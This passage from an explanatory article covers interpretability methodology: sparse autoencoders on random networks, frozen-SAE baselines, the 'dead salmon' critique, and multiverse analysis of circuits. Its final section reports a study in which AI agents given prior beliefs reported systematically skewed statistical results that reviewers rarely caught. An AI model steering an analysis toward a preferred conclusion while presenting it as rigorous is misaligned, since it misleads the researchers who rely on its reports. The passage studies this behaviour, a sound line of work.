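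Here p_v is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token v, among the examples that activate it most. H is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and rises as the activity spreads over more tokens. H increased with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised models, which means most of their latents responded to one or a few tokens.

One latent in layer 20 of the fully randomised Pythia-6.9B responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model used to describe the latents wrongly described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The trained model differs only in degree, since one of its latents also responded mostly to a single word, "Development".

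A latent that responds to a single word is usually easy to describe, so simple latents raise the average interpretability score. In the randomised models, scores fell as H rose. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Counting these latents would test what the network has learned better than averaging the scores of all latents.

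The first version of the paper, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that SAEs give limited insight into the computations a network has learned. The revised version has a narrower title, which concerns automated interpretability metrics. It states that high average scores are not enough to prove that SAEs on trained models find meaningful features, but that the result doesn't imply they fail to find them. This narrower claim fits the evidence much better, because two sets of latents can have the same average score and very different content.

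### Why random networks give interpretable latents

A likely explanation is that the input already has the structure that an SAE looks for, and that random layers preserve it. Suppose an activation is a sparse mixture of features, **x** = D**z**, where the columns of D are the feature directions and most entries of **z** are zero. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

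The directions have changed, but the same few features are active on each input, so an SAE can still find them even though the layer is untrained.

Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with one such step. The outputs were fairly easy to encode sparsely, even when the inputs were noise with no sparse features. When the inputs were GloVe word vectors, the outputs were easier to encode sparsely than the inputs. Random networks may therefore create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve sparsity already in the data. The team did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

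### Frozen sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial features appeared earlier, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions. They may move during training, but the researchers push a direction back whenever its cosine with its starting point falls below 0.8.
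- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active per token. The table shows the paper's main comparison. Single-latent probing measures how well the best single latent predicts a category, such as a text's language. Chance is 0.5 for both probing and interpretability.

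| Measure | Trained SAE | Best baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Single-latent probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |

Causal editing tests whether changing a few latents can alter one fact without affecting others. The researchers replace some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

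Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. No direct reply seems to have appeared yet, but readers can check the conclusion in fairly close detail using the paper's own figures.

The headline figures come from the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all four. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on probing and 0.73 on editing. The researchers drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so the directions aren't entirely arbitrary. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, the decoder's explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

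"Match" is also too strong a word for the full results, which cover two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. With three seeds per setting, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-latent probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. With only three seeds, the tests may have missed real differences in some of the other comparisons.

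The interpretability result is also weaker than it looks because the score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines let the encoder learn freely, so they don't randomise what the score measures. The frozen-encoder baseline does, and the trained SAE clearly scored better than it did. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

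### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point **r** can be written as

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where **u** is a learned direction perpendicular to **r**, and all three vectors have length 1. The squared length of **d** is 0.64 + 0.36, so up to 36% of it lies in a learned direction. The soft-frozen baseline is therefore only partly random.

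Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match, but a rougher one is possible. By the formula for random directions in the section on repeated runs, the best starting direction has a cosine of about 0.10 with any given feature. Turning it towards the feature as far as the limit allows gives about

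$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.995 \approx 0.68.$$

That is just below the usual match threshold of 0.7.

The team also tried stricter limits, which helps show how much the learned part matters. The last row of this table is for the frozen decoder with directions drawn uniformly at random.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned share of squared length | Explained variance | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
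|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (trained SAE) | 100% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The objection about the 36% is only partly right. Reducing the learned share to 10% lowered the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, so the baseline doesn't need the full 36%. But removing the learned share entirely lowered the score to 0.56 and cut explained variance from 0.69 to 0.43. Small learned adjustments seem to account for much of the baseline's performance.

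This is possible because many latents are active at once. At a limit of 0.95, each direction has a learned part of length up to 0.31. If 160 equally strong latents were active and their learned parts all had this maximum length and pointed the same way, those parts would add up to a length of 50. The random parts, which are nearly perpendicular to one another, would add up to only about 12. In this extreme case, the sum would be mostly learned structure even though each direction is almost entirely random.

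In probing, by contrast, the fully frozen decoder scored as well as any of the soft-frozen ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue convincingly that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any category by chance, and the test picks the best of them. Causal editing also selects latents, using a mask trained on examples. The tests used to evaluate an unsupervised method therefore have the same problem as a powerful probe.

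A dictionary that explains none of the variance can still score almost as well as a trained one on some metrics. On Llama-3-8B, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder had zero explained variance and scored 0.50 on probing, which is chance. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Reporting 0.527 without a baseline would mislead readers about how well the latents work at that layer.

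Agreement between seeds might separate trained SAEs from soft-frozen ones better than these four measures. Two soft-frozen runs start from unrelated random directions. Even if two latents move towards the same feature, their cosine is only about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so hardly any would pass a match threshold of 0.7. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, an average of about 75% of latents passed it. Those latents must have roughly 70% or more of their squared length in learned directions, so they can't have stayed close to random starting points. This shows that the data determined most of their direction, but not that they are the features GPT-2 uses.

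### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with standard methods. Some spots in the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs because the researchers had not corrected for the large number of comparisons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same kind of problem. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights. At every layer, they averaged each sentence's activations, split these into principal components, and correlated each component with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. With 12 layers and 20 components per layer, for example, about 12 of 240 tests would be significant by chance.

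A correction for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations, as the paper acknowledges. But a probe also predicted sentiment from the random BERT's activations better than chance, and a correction can't remove that result, because the activations of a random network still depend on the input words, and words such as "awful" are informative about sentiment.

The paper distinguishes four failure modes. The examples in the table come from studies discussed in earlier sections.

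| Failure mode | Meaning | Example in concept discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the seed, data or settings, or lacks a correction for multiple tests | An SAE latent appears in one run out of nine |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits poorly | No flat boundary can isolate the middle one of three concepts on a line |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | SAEs with nearly equal explained variance contain different latents |
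| Mismatch between measure and claim | The measured quantity isn't what the claim is about | A good description of a latent serves as proof that the network learned the concept |

More data and more seeds help with estimation error, and testing a random network can reveal a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem because no amount of the same kind of data can solve it.

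A small example from the paper shows why. A system copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the output still equals X, so A seems to be the mechanism. If the researcher switches off A instead, B seems to be. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one doesn't help. But setting A to 1 while X is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B. Setting B to 1 in the same way rules out the one that uses only A.

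Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a related result for SAE latents. Researchers often select latents whose activity correlates with a behaviour and then intervene on them. Write F(**x**) for the model's output given activation **x**, and compare it with

$$F_{\zeta}(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) + \zeta^{\top}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_1),$$

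where **x**₁ is one observed activation and ζ is a direction perpendicular to all differences between observed activations. The added term is zero on every observed activation, so no correlation or probe can distinguish the two functions. But an intervention that moves the activation along ζ has different effects on them.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent with the strongest statistical association barely changed that probability, while switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis, but the overall results agree with it. Among single latents with a non-zero effect, the direction of change implied by a probe was right for only 17% to 35%, while the direction predicted from the model's gradients was right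 for 91% to 97%.

Researchers can address this kind of non-identifiability in practice by computing the gradients or carrying out the intervention, but they have no equally direct way to choose between two SAE dictionaries that both reconstruct activations well.

### A test against random computation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes a formal test. The analyst runs the method on the trained network and records a score T_obs, such as a probe's accuracy or the share of matching clusters. The analyst then repeats everything on B networks with random weights. The p-value is

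$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where T_b is the score for random network b and the numerator counts the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A test of 12 layers with a standard correction would need at least 239, because each p-value would have to be below 0.05/12.

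The researchers ran this test on three properties, with 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on random networks. For geography, the researchers kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160M and randomised the rest. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates of places. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained network was clearly ahead.

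These results show that much of the information about grammar is already available from the words and remains after they pass through random layers. Comparing BERT with a random network instead of with guessing excludes that information, leaving only what training added. The paper warns against misreading the results as evidence that most layers of BERT lack information about grammar.

The test takes little compute for probes but a lot for SAEs, because a new SAE has to be trained for each random network. Heap and colleagues compared a handful of versions of each model, enough to show that the average scores are similar but too few to get a p-value below 0.05.

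### Which baseline answers which question?

The main reply to the dead salmon argument is that, unlike a dead fish, which has no information about the photographs, a random transformer receives real text and preserves much of its structure. If an SAE finds a latent for the word "small" in a random network, the network's activations do differ when that word is present.

The reply is correct, but it applies only to claims about what information the activations contain. Even a random BERT's activations can contain information about sentiment, so a high score on a random network is a true positive for that kind of claim. The same score is a false positive for the claim that BERT learned to represent sentiment, which needs evidence that training made a difference. An analyst therefore has to choose a baseline that removes exactly what the claim is about.

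| Baseline | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled tags, or random clusters of the same sizes | Any link between clusters and tags | Do the clusters match the tags more often than chance? |
| One random tag per distinct word | Grammar, but not word identity | Could the match come from recognising words? |
| New noise for every token | Consistent information about words | Does the score fall to chance when there is nothing to find? |
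| Random layers with trained word vectors | What the layers learned | Did the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| Fully random weights | Everything the network learned | Did training the network matter at all? |
| Partly trained network | What the network learned later | When during training did the structure appear? |
| Random rotation of the activations | The special role of single neurons | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
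| Frozen encoder or decoder | Part of what the SAE learned | Did the SAE need to learn this part? |

Some of these baselines don't suit every method. A rotation preserves the distances between activations, so Ward clustering returns the same clusters, and a researcher who used rotation as a baseline would wrongly conclude that the clusters are worthless. Frozen SAEs still take a trained network's activations as input, so they can't show whether the network learned anything. Randomising the network can't show whether a trained SAE divides the activations correctly.

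Using several baselines together is more informative than using one. Suppose that 30% of a trained network's clusters match a part of speech. In this invented example, the rate is 18% with random layers and trained word vectors, 10% with fully random weights, and 1% with shuffled tags:

| Step | Match rate rises from | To | Likely source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled tags to random weights | 1% | 10% | The text and the architecture |
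| Random weights to trained word vectors | 10% | 18% | Training of the word vectors |
| Trained word vectors to trained network | 18% | 30% | Training of the layers |

The analyst could then claim that training the layers raised the match rate by 12 percentage points, which is much more specific than "30% of the clusters are parts of speech". This doesn't mean that 12% of the clusters come from the layers, because each network produces its own clusters and the ones that match may be quite different. The 12 points also depend on the number of clusters, the layer and the match threshold, so the analyst has to rerun the baselines whenever one of these changes.

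## How can a claim be tested across many combinations of choices at once?

Most of the studies described above vary one or two choices and hold the rest fixed. For example, Sajjad and colleagues reran ConceptX once with 600 clusters and once with a different word filter. Neither rerun shows the effect of making both changes, and two changes can alter the result together even if neither does alone.

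### Why one change at a time can mislead

The three activations from the section on distance measures, A = (1, 0, 10), B = (0, 1, 10) and C = (2, 0, 20), give a small example. The table shows whether B or C is closer to A under four combinations of choices.

| | Not centred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | B | B |
| Cosine similarity | C | B |

Suppose an analyst starts with Euclidean distance on uncentred data and tests each change separately. She finds that centring leaves the answer unchanged and that switching to cosine similarity changes it to C. She would expect cosine similarity on centred data to give C too, but it gives B. This is called an interaction, because the effect of centring depends on the distance measure.

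For a numerical result f, such as a match rate, the interaction between two changes is

$$f_{\text{both}} - f_{\text{first}} - f_{\text{second}} + f_{\text{neither}}.$$

Suppose the match rate is 30% with the original settings, 28% after either of two changes alone, and 12% after both. Someone who tested each change separately would expect a rate of about 26% after both, so the interaction is −14 percentage points.

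Changing one choice at a time also covers very little of the ground. With d decisions and o_i options for decision i, it tests 1 + Σ(o_i − 1) analyses out of a possible

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d} o_i.$$

For the ten choices listed at the start, with three options each, changing one choice at a time covers only 21 of the 59,049 possible analyses. The untested combinations can matter a lot. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, cite a reanalysis of a project in which many teams studied the same data on immigration and support for the welfare state. In that reanalysis, most of the variation in the teams' results came from interactions between decisions.

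### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices, called a specification, and reports all the results. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and run the rest. The paper adds that this shows which combinations fail to compute, something papers rarely report.

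The name "multiverse analysis" dates from 2016. According to *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, 2026), the first analysis to use the name covered 120 to 210 specifications of a study on fertility, relationship status and political attitudes. Some later analyses have included billions of specifications.

A specification curve plots such results from lowest to highest. Marks below each point show which options produced it, so a reader can see whether, say, all the low results share one option. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) include only specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. Using both log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1), for example, would count nearly the same analysis twice.

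"Specification Curve Analysis" tested its method on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Combining the options for five decisions, such as which storms to leave out, gave 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant.

To judge the curve as a whole, Simonsohn and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the names among the hurricanes and reran all 1,728 specifications. The resulting curves show what to expect when names have no effect. Someone analyzing clusters could do the same by shuffling the part-of-speech tags, although that baseline is easy to beat, as explained earlier.

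### A large test on circuits

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a multiverse analysis of circuits, which differ from clusters and SAE latents. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal connections that is supposed to explain one behaviour. The network was GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 such connections, and the behaviour was completing sentences like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the answer is "Anna".

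Earlier work had already raised doubts about individual choices. By Mahale's account, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that scores for how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour are very sensitive to seemingly minor decisions. Méloux and colleagues (2025) treated circuit discovery as statistical estimation and analysed its variance. Mahale crossed seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

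| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to search for the circuit | 7 |
| Ablation method, which removes the effect of a connection | 7 |
| Altered text that supplies replacement values | 4 (for 5 of the ablation methods) |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Size threshold | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Pairing five ablation methods with four kinds of altered text gives 20 combinations, and two methods that use no altered text bring the total to 22. The number of searches was 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540. Combining each search with four metrics and three thresholds gave 18,480 specifications. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, so 7,561 specifications produced a claim.

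Before the main run, Mahale preregistered the plan, including the decision rules and two draft abstracts, one for each possible outcome. The plan also fixed the program that turned each circuit into a claim. The main version of the claim states whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, so there are nine possible claims.

Two numbers summarise the agreement. If N specifications produce a claim and n_c of them produce claim c, the modal share is the proportion that give the most common claim:

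$$\pi^* = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}.$$

The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, give different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The flip rate was 73.2%, not far from the maximum of about 89% that nine equally common claims would have produced. The most common claim, made in 41.1% of cases, was that the circuit was distributed and in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it was sparse and in the late layers.

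For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. The choice between circuits still wouldn't matter if they performed the same computation, so Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, but Cohen's κ was only 0.015, barely above chance, so the circuits were not interchangeable.

### Fixing one choice

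A regulator or a research field could agree on a standard option for one of the choices. To estimate how much this would help, Mahale compared only pairs of specifications with the same option for that choice:

$$F_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_g P_g F_g}{\sum_g P_g},$$

where each group g contains the specifications that share one option, P_g is the number of pairs in the group and F_g is the flip rate within it.

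| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Altered text | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

No single standard comes close to settling the claim. But this table, like any analysis that changes one choice at a time, can miss interactions between choices. In a separate analysis, Mahale found that the interaction between ablation method and altered text accounted for 79% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size, while the ablation method alone accounted for 4%. Fixing both choices together might therefore help much more than the two rows suggest.

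### The effect of circuit size

The flip rate fell the most, to 27%, when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size. The threshold rule had selected circuits of ten sizes, from 10 to 10,000 connections, and size wasn't one of the seven choices. Part of the drop was inevitable because the claim included size. But when the claim included only the layers, the flip rate still fell from 57% across all sizes to 27% at fixed size.

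Holding size fixed also reversed the comparison with random circuits. With all sizes pooled, random circuits had a flip rate of 68% and seemed more stable than the real ones. At fixed size they were less stable, with a flip rate of 42% compared with 27% for the real ones. The pooled comparison was misleading because random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every component of the network, so they always yield the same claim even though they contain no information about the behaviour.

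The 27% averages over very different cases. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections gave the same claim, so they contributed no disagreement. Without them, the same formula gives about 45%. Real circuits gave conflicting claims less often than random ones only at sizes up to 200 connections. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, they gave conflicting claims more often than random circuits, which at those sizes give the same claim almost automatically.

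About a third of the 7,561 circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size got roughly half the examples right. That is no better than guessing if a correct answer means preferring the right one of two names. Many analysts would reject such a circuit instead of basing a claim on it, so the headline flip rate probably overstates the disagreement between careful analysts.

Concept discovery has a similar problem because settings can change the size of the clusters or the number of latents in use. An analyst who pools specifications should also compare those that produce similar cluster sizes or use similar numbers of latents.

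### When is a claim stable enough?

Mahale wanted to know whether a circuit could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A provider's account of its system is worth little if a second competent analyst would file a contradictory one. The study therefore proposes that a claim is fit to file at tolerance α only if

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

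The preregistered tolerances were 5%, 10% and 20%, so the modal share had to reach at least 80%, but it was only 41%. Even the simplest claim tested, which had only two possible versions, reached 73%.

The main advantage of this rule is that a regulator could apply it without deciding which analysis is correct. But someone still has to decide which specifications are defensible, and a provider could pass by declaring a narrow set. The rule is also more lenient than it looks. If exactly 80% of specifications agree, the flip rate is at least 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, well above the 20% that Mahale preregistered as the threshold for instability. A wrong claim can also pass if all the specifications share the same bias.

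The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had preregistered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it. Discarding specifications also left the four metrics unevenly represented. Comprehensiveness kept almost all of its specifications and makes up 52% of those that remain, while sufficiency lost 78% of its own.

The software lacked some defensible options, and adding them would lower the measured flip rate if most of the new specifications gave the most common claim. The missing options therefore don't justify Mahale's description of the measured rate as a lower bound. The method can also be used on clusters and SAEs, but the percentages don't apply to them.

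### A grid for a concept-discovery claim

Suppose an analyst wants to know which third of BERT's layers matches parts of speech best: the lower (layers 1 to 4), the middle (5 to 8) or the upper (9 to 12). For each specification, she clusters every layer, calculates the share of clusters that match a part of speech, and picks the third with the highest average. She varies six choices:

| Choice | Options | Number |
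|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 400, 600 or 1,000 | 3 |
| Preprocessing | Raw or standardised activations | 2 |
| Algorithm | Ward or average linkage | 2 |
| Match threshold | 80%, 90% or 95% of a cluster | 3 |
| Reference concepts | Fine or coarse part-of-speech tags | 2 |
| Data | Three random samples of sentences | 3 |

This makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 216 specifications. Changing one choice at a time would cover ten of them.

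The full grid takes less computing than its size suggests. Both algorithms build a tree of merges, so the analyst can cut one tree at 400, 600 and 1,000 clusters. Changing the threshold or the tags only requires rescoring the same clusters. She needs 12 trees per layer, or 144 in total. SAEs would take much more computing, since a new dictionary size or sparsity level usually requires a new training run.

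The following verdicts are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose the upper third wins in 130 specifications, the middle third in 60 and the lower third in 26. The modal share is 130/216, or 0.60, and the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{130 \cdot 129 + 60 \cdot 59 + 26 \cdot 25}{216 \cdot 215} \approx 0.55.$$

With three possible verdicts, the flip rate can't go much above 0.67, so a rate of 0.55 means the specifications disagree a lot. The claim that the upper third matches best would fail Mahale's criterion at every tolerance.

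The next step is to find out where the disagreement comes from. Continuing the invented example, suppose the verdicts divide like this between the two sets of tags:

| Tags | Upper | Middle | Lower | Modal share | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 100 | 6 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Fine | 30 | 54 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Both | 130 | 60 | 26 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The analyst could now say that the upper layers match coarse parts of speech best in 93% of specifications, but that it is unclear which layers match fine ones best. This is more useful than the overall modal share of 0.60, and she might have missed it if she had tried only one set of tags.

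Rewolinski and colleagues offer a general way to measure how much each choice matters. They compare specifications that differ only in that choice and average the differences. In its simplest form, the importance of choice i is

$$I_i = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \Phi\big(f(1,b), \ldots, f(o_i,b)\big),$$

where B contains all combinations of the other choices, f(j,b) is the result with option j and the other choices set to b, and Φ measures how much the results differ. For verdicts, Φ can be 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. The grid contains 108 pairs that differ only in their tags. Since the upper third wins 100 times with coarse tags and 30 times with fine ones, at least 70 pairs must change their verdict, so the importance of the tags is at least 0.65.

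A common alternative is to fit a regression that predicts the result from the choices, then use its coefficients to judge how much each choice matters. Rewolinski and colleagues warn that such models often fit poorly, for example because they leave out interactions between choices.

### Bad specifications can hide a real effect

A grid can mislead if it includes poor specifications. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation had a true direct effect of 0.20 on depression. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers. The median effect across the 1,216 specifications was 0.01, and only 27% were significant. A reader would probably have concluded that inflammation has no effect.

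They then kept only the specifications they could justify. For example, they dropped measures known to be unreliable and chose control variables using a causal model. All six remaining specifications gave a significant positive effect, with a median of 0.15, which is close to what one would expect from imperfect measures of inflammation.

However, a second causal model also fitted the data, and its six specifications all gave an estimated effect of about zero. The specifications in a small, carefully chosen multiverse can therefore all give the same wrong result. Del Giudice and Gangestad could tell which model was right only because they had created the data.

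They sort decisions into three types, which also suit concept discovery:

| Type of decision | What to do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The options are equivalent | Include all of them | Which random sample of sentences to cluster |
| One option is clearly better | Leave out the others | Whether to count two-word clusters as matches |
| It is unclear whether one is better | Explore the options separately | Whether to use Ward or average linkage on text |

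The two preprocessing options in the 216-specification grid may not be equally defensible. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a single dimension dominates similarities in some layers of BERT. If that dimension carries little information about grammar, the 108 specifications with raw activations are worse, and including them adds disagreement that is uninformative about the network. If it does carry such information, standardising may be the mistake. Before pooling the two halves of the grid, the analyst should test this by setting the dimension to zero and measuring the effect on BERT's predictions.

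Switching between fine and coarse tags arguably changes the question being tested, since a network could separate nouns from verbs in one layer and singular from plural nouns in another. Rohrer and colleagues warn that when specifications test different questions, it becomes unclear what disagreement between their results means. In the invented example, it is therefore better to report results separately for each set of tags than to report the overall flip rate.

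### Counting specifications is not measuring probability

A modal share of 0.60 does not mean there is a 60% chance that the upper third is the right answer, because the specifications may not be equally credible and an analyst can change the shares just by adding more options of one kind. Rohrer and colleagues cite a review that calls this misreading the "illusion of probability".

The specifications are also not independent. In the example, all 216 verdicts come from 12 sets of trees, 18 from each. Using thresholds of 89%, 90% and 91% would give nearly the same verdict three times and make the evidence look stronger than it is. A significance test that treats the verdicts as 216 independent observations is therefore invalid. Simonsohn and colleagues avoid this problem by rerunning the whole grid on shuffled data. Mahale reports no p-values across specifications, and the study's confidence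 intervals apply only to the chosen grid.

The review cited by Rohrer and colleagues recommends treating a result as possible if any justified specification produces it, even if few do. In the example, that would mean taking all three verdicts seriously. This is logically safer, but Rohrer and colleagues acknowledge that few researchers will find it attractive. It also makes the conclusion very sensitive to a single poor specification.

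### What is a multiverse good for?

Gelman helped introduce multiverse analysis in 2016, but *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), which he co-wrote, advises against taking it too seriously. In a blog post about the paper, one of his co-authors recalls him once saying something like "we didn't think people would actually start doing it."

Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses of a multiverse analysis. Researchers can use one to criticise a published finding, by showing that other reasonable analyses would have given other results. They can also use one to persuade readers that a finding is solid, as Rohrer had done to show that birth order makes little difference to most of the personality traits she examined. Rohrer and colleagues mainly doubt the third use, which is to find the right answer when nobody knows how best to analyse the data.

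Two teams, for example, ran specification curves on the same three data sets about teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that the association with well-being was small. The other made different choices about what to include and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. The teams now disagreed about which set of analyses to run, rather than which single analysis.

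The doubts about the third use also apply to concept discovery. A grid can't establish which layers of BERT "really" contain grammar, because the answer depends on what counts as a match. It is much better at showing that a published claim depends on one unexplained choice, or that it holds across all the choices critics are likely to raise. For these purposes, an analyst may not need hundreds of specifications. Linde and colleagues recommend running a small set of the most important ones and preregistering it, because selecting the set is itself a researcher degree of freedom.

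### AI agents as analysts

Since 2026, researchers have also used AI agents to generate alternative analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent received a short description of a prior belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, but no instruction to reach a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one of them.

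Agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results on all four questions. On immigration, the gap was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration was unrelated to attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained, which must have come from the agents' choices.

These choices would be hard to detect in a finished report. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Human experts judged a sample of 40, and for 31 of these (78%), most of the experts judging the report found no such error.

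In the logs, agents with opposing beliefs obtained nearly the same results in the first round but reacted to them differently. For example, one agent accepted a negative association, while an agent with the opposite belief treated it as a sign of confounding and added controls. The gap between the two groups grew over the ten rounds, and again when each agent picked its final model. The analyst described at the start, who stopped changing the number of clusters once the clusters looked meaningful, behaved in much the same way.

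One such analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a researcher can now search cheaply for a preferred result. Miao and colleagues propose using the same agents as a check. Their m-value is the probability that another plausible analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents carry out and log many analyses. Of the human teams' analyses on immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected if the teams had picked their analyses at random from the same range.

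The m-value has the same weakness as the modal share, because both depend on which analyses the agents try. Agents built on the same language model may favor the same methods, and a method they rarely use will look extreme even if it is the best one.

Agents may be more useful for finding choices that people forget to list. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a study that recovered 1,120 decisions from agents' analyses. About a third didn't fit a list made in advance, and at least one of those changed a conclusion. *ForkSCOPE* therefore extracts decisions from the agents' code and reports, and flags those that appear only in the code. In concept discovery, this could reveal unreported steps such as dropping the first token. A person still has to judge which options are defensible.

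Readers also benefit from seeing alternative analyses. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) showed 48 people either one analysis by an AI agent, chosen because its result was extreme, or several analyses of the same question. Those who saw several relied less on the extreme result and ended up closer to the median of the full multiverse. Participants rarely suggested specific alternatives themselves. Seeing nine analyses helped little more than seeing three, so even a paper that reports two or three well-chosen alternatives could give readers much of the benefit of a full grid.

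## Can preregistration and reporting rules limit the effect of these choices?

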